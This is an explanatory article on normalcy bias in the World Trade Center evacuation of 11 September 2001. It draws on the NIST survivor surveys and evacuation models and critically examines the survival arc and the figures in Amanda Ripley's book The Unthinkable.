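# Normalcy bias in the World Trade Center evacuation of 11 September 2001 and Amanda Ripley's The Unthinkable

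## Normalcy bias and the Twin Towers before 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York, hitting the North Tower at 8:46:30 and the South Tower at 9:02:59. Many people inside did not leave at once, even in the North Tower after it was hit. They talked to colleagues, made telephone calls, packed their bags and tried to find out what had happened. In her 2008 book *The Unthinkable*, the American journalist Amanda Ripley made this delay a well-known example of normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate how likely a disaster is, or how disruptive it will be, because things have usually turned out normal.

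### What the term means

The observation that people usually respond to warnings with disbelief is older than the term "normalcy bias". Sociologists who studied disasters had made it by the 1980s. In *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, a short review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuligowski (2009) wrote that people in burning buildings also tend at first to assume that all is well and that they don't need to act. She traced the finding to a 1969 study of family evacuation by the sociologist Thomas Drabek and to a 1957 report by Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson.

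Psychologists writing in English were using the term "normalcy bias" by 1994. They paired it with an opposite error, "abnormalcy bias", the tendency to underestimate how well victims will cope. The term "normalcy bias" must be a little older. In *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性*, an article on the usefulness of disaster warnings, Osanai (2014) treats the Japanese expression as a translation from English. Osanai believes that the late Osamu Hiroi of the University of Tokyo and others adopted it around the start of the Heisei era in 1989. It is unclear who coined the English term.

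The Japanese usage also differs slightly in meaning. Osanai treats the bias as a defence in which the mind protects itself from severe stress by regarding an abnormal situation as unreal, much as someone whose clothes from last year feel tight decides that they shrank in the wash. The English definition requires only a bad estimate based on long experience of ordinary days. This difference matters in practice because better information should correct a bad estimate but might not overcome a defence.

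In Kuligowski's account of behaviour in fires, people perceive a cue (smoke, a shout, a telephone call from outside), interpret the situation and the risk, decide what to do, and then act. Each new piece of information starts the sequence again. Normalcy bias occurs during interpretation. Popular accounts often confuse it with milling, the disaster researchers' word for checking with other people and sources before deciding what to do. Milling comes after interpretation, and a woman who asks her neighbour what the bang was may already fear the worst and want confirmation. Freezing is also different from normalcy bias, because a person can judge the danger correctly and still be unable to move.

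Optimism bias is harder to distinguish from normalcy bias. It is a standing expectation that one's own future will go better than the evidence warrants, and it affects decisions even when no disaster is imminent, such as whether to buy flood insurance. Normalcy bias, strictly defined, concerns a threat that has arrived or been announced. Osanai's definition of normalcy bias includes the belief that one will be all right even if a disaster comes, which is close to plain optimism, so not every writer separates the two.

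Someone who has sat through twenty false alarms and assumes that the twenty-first is also false has made a sensible estimate, even if it turns out to be wrong. Kuligowski lists frequent false alarms and a feeling of security in the building among the things that make people less likely to recognise a fire. Both are consistent with bias, but also with people learning from experience. To call the judgement biased, one has to show that the person underestimated the danger given what they could see and hear at the time.

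Slowness to leave is weak evidence of normalcy bias on its own. A good case also needs evidence that people had signs of danger, that they judged the danger too low, and that they stayed because of that judgement. A bomb threat against the World Trade Center on 3 August 1977, the day two bombs exploded elsewhere in Manhattan, shows why the third condition matters. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), the evacuation volume of NIST's federal investigation, reports that the threat reached a television station at 9:45 in the morning, but the evacuation of about 35,000 people did not come until after noon. Many of them were reluctant to go because employers had docked their wages for leaving during earlier incidents. People who stay to protect their pay may still judge the risk accurately.

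Yamori (2009) raises a more radical doubt in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, arguing that the bias is not strong when people face an alert but takes shape afterwards, as they try to make sense of an emergency whose outcome they now know. The argument is theoretical and does not show that nobody underestimates danger. It does make interviews with survivors less reliable as evidence, because a man who says months later that he "didn't realise how serious it was" already knows the outcome when he describes his state of mind.

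### Why researchers gave up on panic

Until the 1980s, people usually assumed that panic was the overriding response to an emergency, whatever the building or the threat, according to *Appendix B1 Resident decision making*, a literature review published by the UK government. Little evidence supported this assumption. In *Myth of Panic*, Keating (1982) recalled reviewing the psychological literature with Elizabeth Loftus in 1974 and finding little data on what people do in fires. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's forerunner, acknowledged in a 1980 report on an international seminar that fire protection experts had until recently relied mainly on experience and intuition about occupants.

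From the 1970s on, researchers studied panic more closely, and many came to regard it as a convenient myth. According to *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, an article from CTIF, the international fire-service association, attributing a tragedy to panic blames the occupants when the building's design or management may have been at fault. Normalcy bias is open to a similar objection, since it also locates the problem in people's heads. The objection doesn't justify rejecting the concept, but it is a reason to ask what the building's managers had told people to do.

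Guylène Proulx, a fire researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, argued for years against the idea that people panic in fires. According to National Research Council Canada's *Studying our Built Environment*, she told a lecture audience that the panicking office worker is a "myth" and that "people cope the best they can with the information they have". In *Cool Under Fire*, Proulx (2002) explained that deciding in a fire differs from deciding on an ordinary day because far more is at stake, there is little time, and the information is ambiguous, incomplete, unusual and hard to improve. Such poor information is enough to make a sensible person hesitate and ask around, even without any bias. A year later, in *Playing With Fire*, Proulx (2003) examined why people linger in burning buildings, which is nearly the opposite problem to panic.

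Fire Engineering's *Evaluating the Human Factor on the Fireground* describes two well-known cases of delay that look extraordinary in hindsight. At King's Cross underground station in London in 1987, commuters kept to their routines and continued into the burning station. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, many patrons stayed at their tables as smoke entered the room. The magazine's estimate that 70 to 80 percent of people become stunned and "sheep-like" deserves less trust. Disaster researchers say that the dazed, helpless victim of popular imagination exists but is very rare, and staying at a table does not necessarily mean that a diner was unable to leave.

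In 2024, Daniel Nilsson of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand was still discussing on the podcast Fire Science Show whether panic could be both a myth and a reality. But by 2001, specialists in fire behaviour already had good reason to expect office workers to hesitate in an emergency, and less reason to expect them to stampede.

### Three stairwells and an instruction to wait

Under the Twin Towers' emergency rules, most people were supposed to wait before evacuating. Each building had 110 storeys. People reached their offices by elevator, and those on higher floors changed cars at "sky lobbies" on the 44th and 78th floors. Each tower had three emergency stairwells, two of them 44 inches wide and one 56 inches. Earlier plans, drawn to New York's 1938 building code, had six. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that built and ran the complex, had its designers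 work instead to drafts of what became the 1968 code, which allowed twice as many people for the same width of stair.

At certain floors, mostly those that held machinery, the stairwells also turned into corridors before continuing down. Some of these corridors were more than 100 feet long, with several right-angled turns. Anyone who had never walked the route would have had no reason to expect them.

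A full tower could not be emptied quickly through its three stairwells, and the emergency plan relied instead on phased evacuation. People on the fire floor and the floors immediately around it would go down to three floors below the fire, and everyone else would stay where they were until told otherwise. The prepared announcement for the public address system included the sentence "Please wait until we announce your floor number over the public address system." In computer simulations that Averill and colleagues later ran, a phased evacuation took between 4 and 11 minutes, depending on how long people delayed before starting. Emptying an undamaged tower with its full complement of 19,800 workers and no visitors took at least 92 to 112 minutes.

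Port Authority policy called for a fire drill every six months. Tenants received three days' notice and heard a loudspeaker announcement immediately before the drill. When the alarm sounded, the floor warden (a tenant's employee responsible for evacuating the floor) and the warden's helpers gathered people in the central hallway near a stairwell. There the fire safety team pointed out the nearest stairs and explained phased evacuation. They told people to keep out of the elevators and to obey the deputy fire safety director, who worked from the lobby. The written procedure required occupants to assemble outside the stairwell but not to walk down it.

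The drills make later behaviour harder to interpret. A person forty floors from a fire who stayed put and listened for an announcement was doing what the drills had taught, so her waiting is poor evidence of how dangerous she thought the fire was. The drills could also have led her to underestimate the danger, because every alarm had meant standing in a hallway and then going back to work. Her staying does not show which explanation is correct.

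### The evacuation of 1993

The plan's first major test came at 12:18 p.m. on 26 February 1993, when terrorists exploded a bomb in the garage beneath the complex, killing six people and injuring 1,042. Smoke rose through the elevator and stairwell shafts so fast that, by one account, people on the 44th floor of the North Tower could see only about a foot ahead within a minute or so. The explosion also knocked out the emergency communication system, so occupants never received the announcements that phased evacuation depended on.

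Many people left early anyway. Jeannine Ali, who worked on the 45th floor of the North Tower, felt the building shake and then saw acrid smoke pouring from the air vents. In the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *Survivor Story* she recalls telling the office controller, "You can stay if you want, but we are getting out!" Hers is only one survivor's account, but it fits Kuligowski's finding that people recognise a fire more readily when they notice several consistent cues.

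People took far longer to get out than to decide to leave. Those from the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to reach the exits, through smoke that grew heavier on the way down. The emergency lighting in the stairwells failed completely within about an hour and a quarter. A committee later set up by the city's building and fire commissioners found that unfamiliar changes in the route had added to the confusion.

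According to the chronology in Averill and colleagues, the tenant floors were clear by 4 p.m., about four hours after the explosion, and the last people were out of stalled elevators by 8 p.m., about eight hours after it. A group of kindergarten children spent about five hours in one of those elevators. Other accounts say rescuers went on finding people in their offices for six or ten hours, but this chronology supports neither figure. The people who left in the later hours had been trapped, so their delay does not show reluctance to leave.

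Evacuation delay, the time between a person's first awareness that something was wrong and the start of their evacuation, would bear on normalcy bias. *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation* (Fahy and Proulx, 1997) reports data on response times and first actions from a survey of the towers' fire safety teams. Over 400 of the roughly 1,600 members replied. Because they had special duties in an emergency, their timing may not represent everyone else's. The number of people involved was also uncertain. *Study of Occupant Behavior During the World Trade Center Evacuation* (Fahy, 1995) put the number who left the whole complex at over 100,000, while a commentator in Fire Engineering's *HAVE WE LEARNED THE EVACUATION LESSONS?* showed that estimates for the two towers alone could range from 30,000 to 80,000, depending on the floor space allowed per person.

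The Port Authority then spent about $250 million on repairs and safety. Workers put luminous paint on the stair treads and handrails and gave the stairwell lights several sources of power, with battery backup for every other fixture. They also installed a new fire alarm system and lobby command stations, and finished installing the sprinklers. Floor wardens received flashlights, whistles and training, and the fire department joined the drills.

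These changes seem to have helped. Gershon (2011) credits structural and organisational improvements after 1993 with a more timely evacuation in 2001, and EHS Today's *1993 WTC Bombing Probably Saved Lives on 9/11* (2004) credits better evacuation plans, signs and stairwell lighting. Both rest on work at Columbia University's school of public health, so they are not independent. The improvements made the stairs easier to use once people had entered them. Each tower still had three stairwells, and the 2001 emergency manual still contained the announcement asking people to wait for their floor number.

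## How long people waited on September 11: the NIST investigation

At 8:46:30 American Airlines Flight 11 struck floors 93 to 99 of the North Tower and destroyed every stairwell and elevator there and on floor 92. Nobody above the 91st floor survived. United Airlines Flight 175 hit floors 78 to 84 of the South Tower at 9:02:59, about sixteen and a half minutes later. The South Tower collapsed first, at 9:58:59, 56 minutes after it was hit. The North Tower collapsed at 10:28:22, 102 minutes after it was hit. Averill and colleagues estimate that about 8,900 people were in the North Tower and 8,540 in the South Tower when the first plane struck, fewer than half as many as the buildings could hold.

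People in most parts of both towers could wait ten minutes and still get out. People high in the South Tower had sixteen and a half minutes to get below floor 78, but they had no way of knowing that.

### How the investigators questioned survivors

NIST began with 745 published accounts from 435 survivors, which helped it decide what to ask. Its contractor then drew 13,000 names at random from each tower's list of badge holders, leaving out floors 92 and above in the North Tower. Interviewers spoke by telephone with 803 people who had been inside, 440 from the North Tower and 363 from the South Tower. The margin of error for either tower's percentages is at most five points.

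The overall response rate was about 23 percent, and on floors 76 to 91 of the North Tower it was 13 percent. The investigators gave the answers from those floors more weight but never established why fewer people there took part. Weighting cannot correct the results if the people who declined had waited longer than those who agreed.

Averill and colleagues relied on six focus groups and more than 225 face-to-face interviews of about two hours each to learn why people acted as they did. The interviewer first let the survivor tell the whole story without interruption. They then went through it again together and recorded the cue, action and reason for each step in a table. The interviews are good evidence of why someone waited, but they are poor evidence of how many people did, because the investigators chose many of the interviewees for what they had seen or for their duties in the building.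 Yamori's objection about hindsight applies to all the interviews.

### Minutes before leaving

Averill and colleagues measured evacuation delay up to the moment a person left their floor. Many people decided to go quickly and then did several other things before they reached the stairs, and the measure includes that time. The telephone survey gave these delays, in minutes:

| Tower and floors | A quarter had left by | Half had left by | Three quarters had left by | Most common answer | Average |
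|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, basement to 42 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5.7 |
| North, 43 to 76 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4.8 |
| North, 77 to 91 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 7.4 |
| South, basement to 42 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6.3 |
| South, 43 to 76 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |

Departures in each part of the towers peaked in the first minute or two and then tailed off. A few people waited more than half an hour, and a handful more than an hour. These long waits raise the averages well above the medians, so an average of about six minutes exaggerates how long a typical survivor waited. In the North Tower, 91 percent of survivors had started down before the second plane hit. The longer delays on floors 77 to 91 are unlikely to be due to chance, but delays in the lower and middle thirds of the North Tower did not differ reliably.

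Before leaving, 70 percent of North Tower survivors talked to others, 46 percent gathered belongings, 30 percent helped someone and 23 percent searched for someone. Sixteen percent used the phone, 6 percent fought fire or smoke, and 3 percent kept working. Many people did several of these things. One survivor from a floor in the 90s tried to call the company's head office, called home, checked that the server was still running and stopped a man's bleeding with a first aid kit. The survivor then left with a briefcase, a fire extinguisher and four diet sodas.

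Some of the waiting was involuntary. On one floor in the 80s people had to dig through fallen ceiling to open their only door. On another, workers packed wet towels around the doors against the smoke until a firefighter and a building employee came for them. Others waited for instructions, as the fire drills had taught them to do. Fourteen of 124 North Tower survivors interviewed in person gave this as something they had done. Staff in the lobby did order an evacuation over the loudspeakers within about ten minutes, but damage to the equipment probably kept the order from reaching the floors. (In the telephone survey 14 percent did report getting information from the public address system, a discrepancy that the investigators left unexplained.)

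The clearest case of normalcy bias in the published interviews is a survivor from a floor in the 60s of the North Tower whose fax had failed to go through. This person felt safe because they had learned from documentaries that the building was safe, so they underestimated the danger and went back to the fax machine.

When they first noticed that something was wrong, 41 percent of North Tower survivors believed their own lives were at risk. By the time they left their floors, 52 percent did. Normalcy bias could explain why nearly half never felt in personal danger before leaving, but some people who felt safe left at once. A South Tower survivor from a floor in the 80s went straight to the stairs and recalled, "I didn't think I was in danger at this point." It is also hard to say that people well below the fire misjudged what they could see, since firefighters climbing the same stairs did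 not know that the buildings would collapse.

### The South Tower before its own strike

For sixteen minutes people in the South Tower were in an undamaged building beside a burning one. About half of the survivors first noticed a noise, and only 11 percent felt anything move. At that point 52 percent thought that other people's lives were in danger, but only 29 percent thought that their own were. The share who thought their own lives were in danger rose to 42 percent before they left. Fifty-seven percent gathered belongings, a larger share than in the North Tower, and 6 percent kept working, twice the North Tower's share. A survivor from a floor in the 50s described colleagues wondering whether to close the trading desk and "assume the day was over". Someone on a floor above 100 packed a bag, planning to go to the gym and then return to the office.

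People in the South Tower got contradictory advice. From 8:49 the Port Authority police told people who phoned from the tower to leave, but a guard in the lobby sent an elevator full of people back up. At about 9:00 a building-wide announcement said that there was a fire in the other tower, that the South Tower was secure, and that people should return to their offices. Averill and colleagues reconstructed the wording from survivors' memories. Some survivors had taken it as an order, others as a suggestion. At 9:02, less than a minute before the plane struck, a second announcement told people instead that they might "start an orderly evacuation" if conditions on their floor warranted it. Someone on a floor in the 90s was calling home at the time, and the answering machine recorded the announcement.

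The first announcement came too late to explain most of the delay that survivors reported, since a majority of them had already set off, but it did turn some people back. One survivor left the stairs, took an elevator to an office on a floor in the 30s and was telling a spouse that all was well when the plane hit. Another, coming down from a floor in the 70s, shouted to people on the stairs to keep going, and admitted deliberately misleading them about the announcement.

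Between 86 and 91 percent of South Tower survivors, depending on the survey question, had started to leave before the plane struck their building. Investigators interviewed 66 survivors from the tower in person, and eight of them had not started to leave by then. Five of the eight were company leaders or fire wardens. The other three had decided more than once to leave, but were delayed by announcements, ringing telephones and the wish to collect belongings. Duty and interruptions explain more of the waiting in this small group than disbelief does. The group does not include people on the highest floors who obeyed the announcement and died.

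### From cues to delay

To find out which of these things lengthened the wait, Averill and colleagues fitted a causal model to the telephone answers. It has seven variables: environmental cues (C), the person's floor (F), information received without asking (I), perceived risk (R), seeking information (S), pre-evacuation actions (A) and delay (D). Leaving out constants and error terms, the model consists of four linear equations:

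- R = b₁C + b₂F + b₃I
- S = b₄C + b₅F + b₆I + b₇R
- A = b₈C + b₉F + b₁₀I + b₁₁R + b₁₂S
- D = b₁₃C + b₁₄F + b₁₅I + b₁₆R + b₁₇S + b₁₈A

Each coefficient b measures the direct effect of one variable while the others in the same equation stay fixed. A variable can also act indirectly. For example, perceived risk affects actions (b₁₁), which affect delay (b₁₈). The size of that indirect effect is the product of the two coefficients.

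In the North Tower, people who were higher up, or who saw or felt more signs that something was wrong, sought more information. Those who sought information then did more to get ready, which took time. This was the main pattern of delay in that tower. The South Tower followed the same pattern, except that perceived risk also mattered. Being higher up and noticing more signs made people feel more at risk, and people who felt at risk sought more information and did more before leaving. The investigators explain the difference by the fact that the first plane came without warning, while people in the South Tower had time to wonder whether their building would be next.

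Perceived risk had no direct effect on delay in either tower (b₁₆ was close to zero), but it lengthened the wait indirectly. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009) reanalysed the telephone data in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* and likewise found that people who viewed the event as more serious tended to take longer. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account based on normalcy bias, which predicts that people who thought they were safe would be the slowest.

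This result calls for caution, though, because the investigators based the causal order of the variables largely on earlier theory. People who stayed longer also had more time to see smoke and grow afraid, so delay may have raised their perceived risk. *Model Building* (Kuligowski, 2015) treats risk perception as the key factor in predicting when simulated occupants decide to leave. The two approaches are compatible if fear largely determines when people decide to go, and what they do next determines how soon they leave the floor.

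The model accounted for 49 percent of the variation in delay in the North Tower and 56 percent in the South Tower, which is high for a study of human behaviour. Part of this result is almost true by definition, because the strongest predictor was the number of actions people took before evacuating, and the time spent on those actions is part of the delay.

Survivors from floors 77 to 91 of the North Tower waited longest, although the direct effect of being on a higher floor was a shorter delay. If two people had seen the same damage, asked the same questions and done the same things before leaving, the one on the higher floor would have left sooner, according to the model, perhaps because the way out was longer. But people on high floors had usually seen more damage, and they asked and did more before they left. These indirect effects outweighed the direct one. In a separate model of the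 North Tower, with floor as the only predictor, Averill and colleagues found that delay increased with height.

### What the delay cost

About 1,500 occupants of the North Tower died, and at least 1,355 of them were above the 91st floor when the plane struck. They had no way down, so leaving sooner would not have saved them. About 107 of the dead had been lower in the building. Averill and colleagues attribute most of these 107 deaths to people being trapped by debris, carrying out emergency duties or starting to leave extremely late, but do not say how many died for each reason. More than 99 percent of occupants below the impact floors of the two towers got out.

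The towers were less than half full, which reduced the number of deaths. The investigators simulated the morning with both towers full and estimated that about 14,000 people would have died. About 2,400 of them would have started below the impact in the North Tower and not got out before it collapsed. The estimate is rough, because the investigators had to adjust the model until it matched the real evacuation, and nobody had validated such models for 110-storey buildings. In simulations of a full, undamaged tower, delay made little difference to how long the evacuation took. In one of the two models, spreading departures over ten minutes lengthened it only from 110 minutes to 112, because people who left immediately would have had to queue on the stairs.

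Delay mattered most for people high in the South Tower. Of the roughly 630 occupants who died there, 619 were on or above floor 78 when the plane struck and 11 were below it. By then, about three quarters of the people who had started the morning above floor 78 had gone below it. After the strike, only 18 people at or above the impact floors escaped, by the one stairwell that was still passable, and one of them later died of injuries. The investigators estimate that leaving early and using elevators together saved roughly 3,000 lives in this tower. They assumed that otherwise nobody would have left before the strike and that people would then have come down at the North Tower's rate.

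Someone on floor 90 of the South Tower, for example, had to go down 13 floors to reach floor 77. At 1.2 floors a minute, the median pace on the North Tower's stairs, that takes about 11 minutes and leaves less than 6 minutes for delay. At 2 floors a minute, it takes six and a half minutes and leaves about 10. On floors 43 to 76 of the North Tower, half the survivors took 5 minutes or more to leave and a quarter took 10 or more. Delays that were harmless there would have killed many people on floor 90. At the slower pace, anyone who walked down from floor 97 or above would have been too late even if they had left at once, which is one reason the elevators saved so many. Some of the dead had already left their offices and were in the sky lobby on the 78th floor, waiting for an elevator or deciding whether to go back up.

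The survey also understates delays on the upper floors of the South Tower because it could include only survivors. Those from floors 77 to 110 reported an average delay of 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.1 minutes on the floors just below them. People on the upper floors who waited much longer mostly died, so the average mainly reflects those who left quickly. Averill and colleagues recognised the problem, could not measure it, and left those floors out of their comparisons. The North Tower's figures are much less affected because so few people below floor 92 died.

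Peacock, Averill and Kuligowski (2013), in *Analysis of Egress From the World Trade Center Towers*, examined where the dead had been when each tower was hit. Investigators could not tell from a location how long someone had waited or why. For that they had only fragments, such as emergency calls and the memories of people who had been on the telephone with someone inside. One of these people was listening to a caller on a floor in the 90s of the South Tower describe people jumping from the North Tower when the second plane struck. After some screaming, the line went silent. The caller clearly knew that something terrible was happening next door, but nobody can now say whether the caller thought the South Tower was safe, had heard the announcement or was about to leave.

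## Amanda Ripley's account: denial, deliberation and the decisive moment

Ripley reported on the attacks for Time magazine. A few years later, while looking for an anniversary story, she went to a meeting of survivors in an office above Times Square. To her surprise, the survivors were handing round a sign-up sheet for a lecture circuit, because they wanted to tell other people what they wished they had known. In *Reacting to the Unthinkable* (2008), a talk for the US Foreign Service Institute, Ripley traced her interest in the subject to that meeting.

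Ripley first wrote about the subject at length in *How to Get Out Alive*, a *Time* article of 25 April 2005. She argued that people in shipwrecks, hurricanes, plane crashes and fires go through "remarkably similar stages", almost always beginning with intense disbelief (Ripley, 2005). She used the term normalcy bias in the article, but did not set out three stages until her 2008 book, where she called the sequence the survival arc.

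### Denial on the 73rd floor

Ripley's main case of denial is Elia Zedeño, who managed five people at the Port Authority on the 73rd floor of the North Tower. The 1993 bombing had trapped her in a smoky elevator for about an hour. When the plane struck in 2001, she felt the building lurch as if it might topple, held on to her desk, lifted her feet off the floor and shouted "What's happening?" She badly wanted someone to tell her that everything was fine. A colleague screamed at her to get out, but she still walked in circles looking for things to take, and picked up her purse and a mystery novel. Her descent took more than an hour.

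Ripley argues that the brain makes sense of the present by matching it to patterns from the past. This works so well on ordinary days that people are slow to recognise an exception. She adds that people also tend to react too little for a social reason, since most ominous situations turn out to be harmless and anyone who reacts strongly risks looking foolish. Fear of embarrassment is not normalcy bias in the strict sense, because someone who feels it may suspect the truth. In her 2008 talk Ripley said that temporary and junior staff were among the last to leave the towers, partly because they feared losing their jobs or pay.

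The 2005 article also attributed the delay to the brain needing 8 to 10 seconds to process each new piece of complex information, and longer under stress. That might account for a minute of confusion, but hardly for several minutes of telephoning and packing.

Zedeño is an awkward example of normalcy bias because she did not underestimate the danger at first. In the first seconds she expected the ceiling to fall and the building to cave in. Ripley describes her as frightened and aware that something was terribly wrong, yet unwilling to leave. Her reluctance is closer to Osanai's idea of a defence against stress than to a misjudgement of the danger. Her clearer misjudgements came later, on the stairs. She supposed that the pilot had had a heart attack and then, when she learned of the second plane, that two pilots had been racing. She was already leaving by then, so these mistakes cannot explain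 why she started late, though they may have kept her from hurrying. All of this depends on what she remembered years afterwards.

Ripley sees some use in the delay. In WHYY's *What we learned about disaster response from 9/11*, a radio report from about 2015, she says that denial softens the shock and can keep a person from freezing altogether. If so, a person with less denial would not necessarily have left sooner.

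### Deliberation and the decisive moment

In the second stage people try to work out what is happening and what to do, usually together. The book divides this stage into fear, resilience and group behaviour.

Ripley's main example of fear is Diego Asencio, the US ambassador to Colombia, whom gunmen took hostage at an embassy party in Bogotá. In *From Plane Crashes to Terrorist Attacks*, an interview with the podcast host Brett McKay, she says the sound of gunfire set off Asencio's amygdala, a part of the brain central to managing threats, before he knew what he was hearing. Stress hormones then boost the large muscles, and the blood clots more easily, but people reason badly and may lose their peripheral vision or even their hearing. According to a review in City Journal, Asencio mastered his fear by talking to himself, and realised that he was more worried about behaving dishonourably than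 about dying.

Some people recover from this state faster than others. According to the same review, research has found high levels of the compound neuropeptide Y in the blood of people who perform well under extreme stress. Ripley accepts that genes may play a part but thinks experience probably matters more. She also recommends practising slow, counted breathing.

To explain how groups behave, she returns to the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire of 1977, which killed 167 people. Ripley (2008), in *How to Survive A Disaster*, reports that the sociologists Norris Johnson and William Feinberg used police interviews with hundreds of survivors to estimate that 60 percent of employees had tried to help, compared with 17 percent of guests. Hostesses led out the people they had seated but passed by other sections. Doctors who had come to dine treated the injured. These findings suggest that patrons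 stayed at their tables as smoke came in partly because they were guests and expected the staff to tell them what to do.

The decisive moment is when people act or fail to act. Ripley discusses panic, paralysis and heroism under this heading, and finds panic rare. Her main case in discussing panic is the fatal crowd crushes at the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, which she blames on density and poor crowd management. Most victims of such crushes suffocate because the people behind them cannot see that someone has fallen and keep moving forward.

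Paralysis is more common in her account. When the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, survivors saw whole groups of passengers sitting or standing motionless. Ripley bases her explanation on the work of the psychologist Gordon Gallup, who studied animals that go limp when a predator traps them. Many predators leave prey that does not struggle, so the reflex can save an animal's life, but it is useless on a sinking ship. The psychologist Daniel Johnson produced similar behaviour in a laboratory in the 1970s by asking people to do basic but unfamiliar tasks under pressure. About 45 percent stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more.

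Ripley admits that the research on heroism is thin. She illustrates heroism with Roger Olian, who jumped into the icy Potomac to reach survivors of a plane crash.

Milam (2024), in *Book Review*, reports Ripley's caution that the stages are not necessarily linear and that people often go through them more than once. In her talk, Ripley said that the phases "recycle" as people make their way out. The book's three parts also group topics as much as they describe steps. Ripley discusses fear in the second part, although Zedeño was afraid from the moment of impact, and paralysis in the third, although some people freeze at once.

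Ripley built the survival arc from interviews with survivors, firefighters, psychologists and military trainers, and from published research, much of it on soldiers and plane crashes, rather than from a test. Experiments, including Johnson's, support some parts of the arc, but they do not show that people pass through three stages. The arc is also difficult to refute because its stages can repeat and change order. If someone left immediately, one can say that their denial was very short. To test the arc, researchers would have to decide beforehand which actions count as denial and which as deliberation, and then record when each person did them.

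### Rehearsal

Ripley's remedy is to prepare the brain before an emergency. Her example of a quick response in the 2005 article is Manuel Chea, a systems administrator on the 49th floor of the North Tower. He ran for the nearest stairwell as soon as the building stopped swaying, while some colleagues gathered their things. He was outside an hour later. His house in Queens had burned down the year before, and he had been through a serious earthquake in Peru as a child and smaller ones in Los Angeles. He thought these experiences might explain his speed.

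People may learn from a past disaster to leave quickly, but Averill and colleagues found that 29 percent of North Tower survivors started to leave within one minute, and presumably few of them had Chea's history. People can also learn from a past disaster that they have plenty of time. Zedeño had once spent an hour in a smoke-filled elevator, and she was slow. Peter Miller, who worked in the mid-60s of the same tower, told WHYY that the 1993 evacuation had given him and his colleagues "a false sense of confidence".

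Planned drills should have a more predictable effect, and Ripley's model for them is Rick Rescorla, head of security at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, the largest tenant in the complex. In 1990 he and an old army friend warned the Port Authority about the parking garage where terrorists exploded a bomb three years later. After the bombing he ran frequent surprise drills for the whole company. Employees met in the hallway between the stairwells and walked down two by two to the 44th floor while Rescorla timed them. He told them to ignore Port Authority instructions in a real emergency. His drills went much further than the building's own. According to NIST's *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster*, a briefing given in April 2005, city law prohibited requiring occupants to practise evacuating by the stairs.

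On September 11 Rescorla used a bullhorn to order everyone out. After the second plane hit, he sang Cornish songs to calm people on the stairs. Colleagues last saw him on the 10th floor, heading up. Ripley reports that 13 Morgan Stanley employees died, including Rescorla and four of his security officers, and that the other 2,687 were safe.

The story does not prove that drills save lives, although it is often told as if it did. HSToday's *September 11* places the company on floors 59 to 74 of the South Tower, all below the floors that the plane hit. The company's survival rate was 99.5 percent (2,687 of 2,700), about the same as for everyone below the impact floors. Most of Rescorla's colleagues would probably have survived without his drills. An early start would have mattered far more if the plane had struck twenty floors lower.

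The drills may still have changed what people did. Kevin Laub, a Morgan Stanley manager on the 62nd floor, at first misread the danger, as normalcy bias predicts, and put the explosion down to repairs that a memo had mentioned the day before. He also went back for his backpack. But he left within a minute or two, because a senior supervisor who had lived through the 1993 bombing ordered everyone to go. Laub told HSToday that he could not remember walking from his office to the stairwell, only arriving at the place where the drills began. When he was near the 27th floor, a loudspeaker announcement told people to return to their offices. A woman asked whether they should, and everyone around her answered "No!"

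### Checking the figures

Ripley's best-known figure is that survivors waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs. She attributes it to NIST, and it agrees with the averages in NIST's telephone survey. Robyn Gershon's separate survivor study at Columbia University also found an average of six minutes. The figure is compatible with NIST's medians of three to five minutes because a few long waits can raise an average well above the median. If five people wait 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 minutes, the median is 3 minutes and the average is 6, although four of the five left sooner than that.

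Some of her other figures need more correction. She writes in the article that at least 70 percent of survivors talked to others before trying to leave, but NIST's 70 percent figure covers only the North Tower. She also writes that about 1,000 people shut down their computers. NIST's figure for the North Tower is 6 percent, or about 450 of its 7,500 survivors. Her total is possible, but it requires about 7 percent of South Tower survivors to have done the same.

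Ripley also writes in the 2005 article that at least 135 people who in theory had open stairwells and enough time never got out. Twenty days earlier, NIST had counted 118 dead who were below the impact floors of a known tower, and another 30 who were below the impact but whose tower was unknown. Neither 118 nor the combined 148 matches Ripley's number. Her description also leaves out the people that debris or emergency duties kept inside.

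Ripley uses the slow descent, about a minute per floor, as further evidence of denial and deliberation. She is roughly right about the pace, since NIST's figure for the North Tower was 48 seconds per floor. That is about half the slowest speed in the standard engineering handbook. In her 2008 talk she argued that crowding could not explain the slow pace because the buildings were half full. Yet 73 percent of North Tower survivors and 69 percent of South Tower survivors told the investigators that crowded stairwells had slowed them down.

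### John Leach and the 80 percent

The 2005 article divides people in disasters into three groups. About 10 to 15 percent stay calm and act efficiently. Another 15 percent or fewer weep, scream or otherwise get in the way. The rest, by subtraction at least 70 percent, do very little. Ripley describes them as "stunned and bewildered", a phrase she takes from a 2004 article by the British psychologist John Leach in *Aviation, Space, and Environmental Medicine*.

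A common claim is that 80 percent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. This may be a garbled version of Leach's estimate that most people are stunned, since the numbers are close, but no clear citations link the two. His estimate would not support the claim anyway, because a stunned person may have judged the danger correctly.

NIST's telephone survey does not support the 80 percent figure either. Only 59 percent of respondents in the North Tower and 71 percent in the South Tower did not at first feel in personal danger, and it is very unlikely that all of them showed normalcy bias.

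### The 2024 edition

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Ripley's publisher noticed that the book was selling better and asked her to update it. The revised edition of *The Unthinkable* (Ripley, 2024), published on 20 August 2024, keeps the three parts. Its main addition is a chapter on distrust, which Ripley places under denial. She argues that officials withhold facts because they expect the public to panic, and that the public then stops believing officials. This widens the meaning of denial to include people who ignore a warning because the mayor has lied before, even if they do not expect things to turn out normal.

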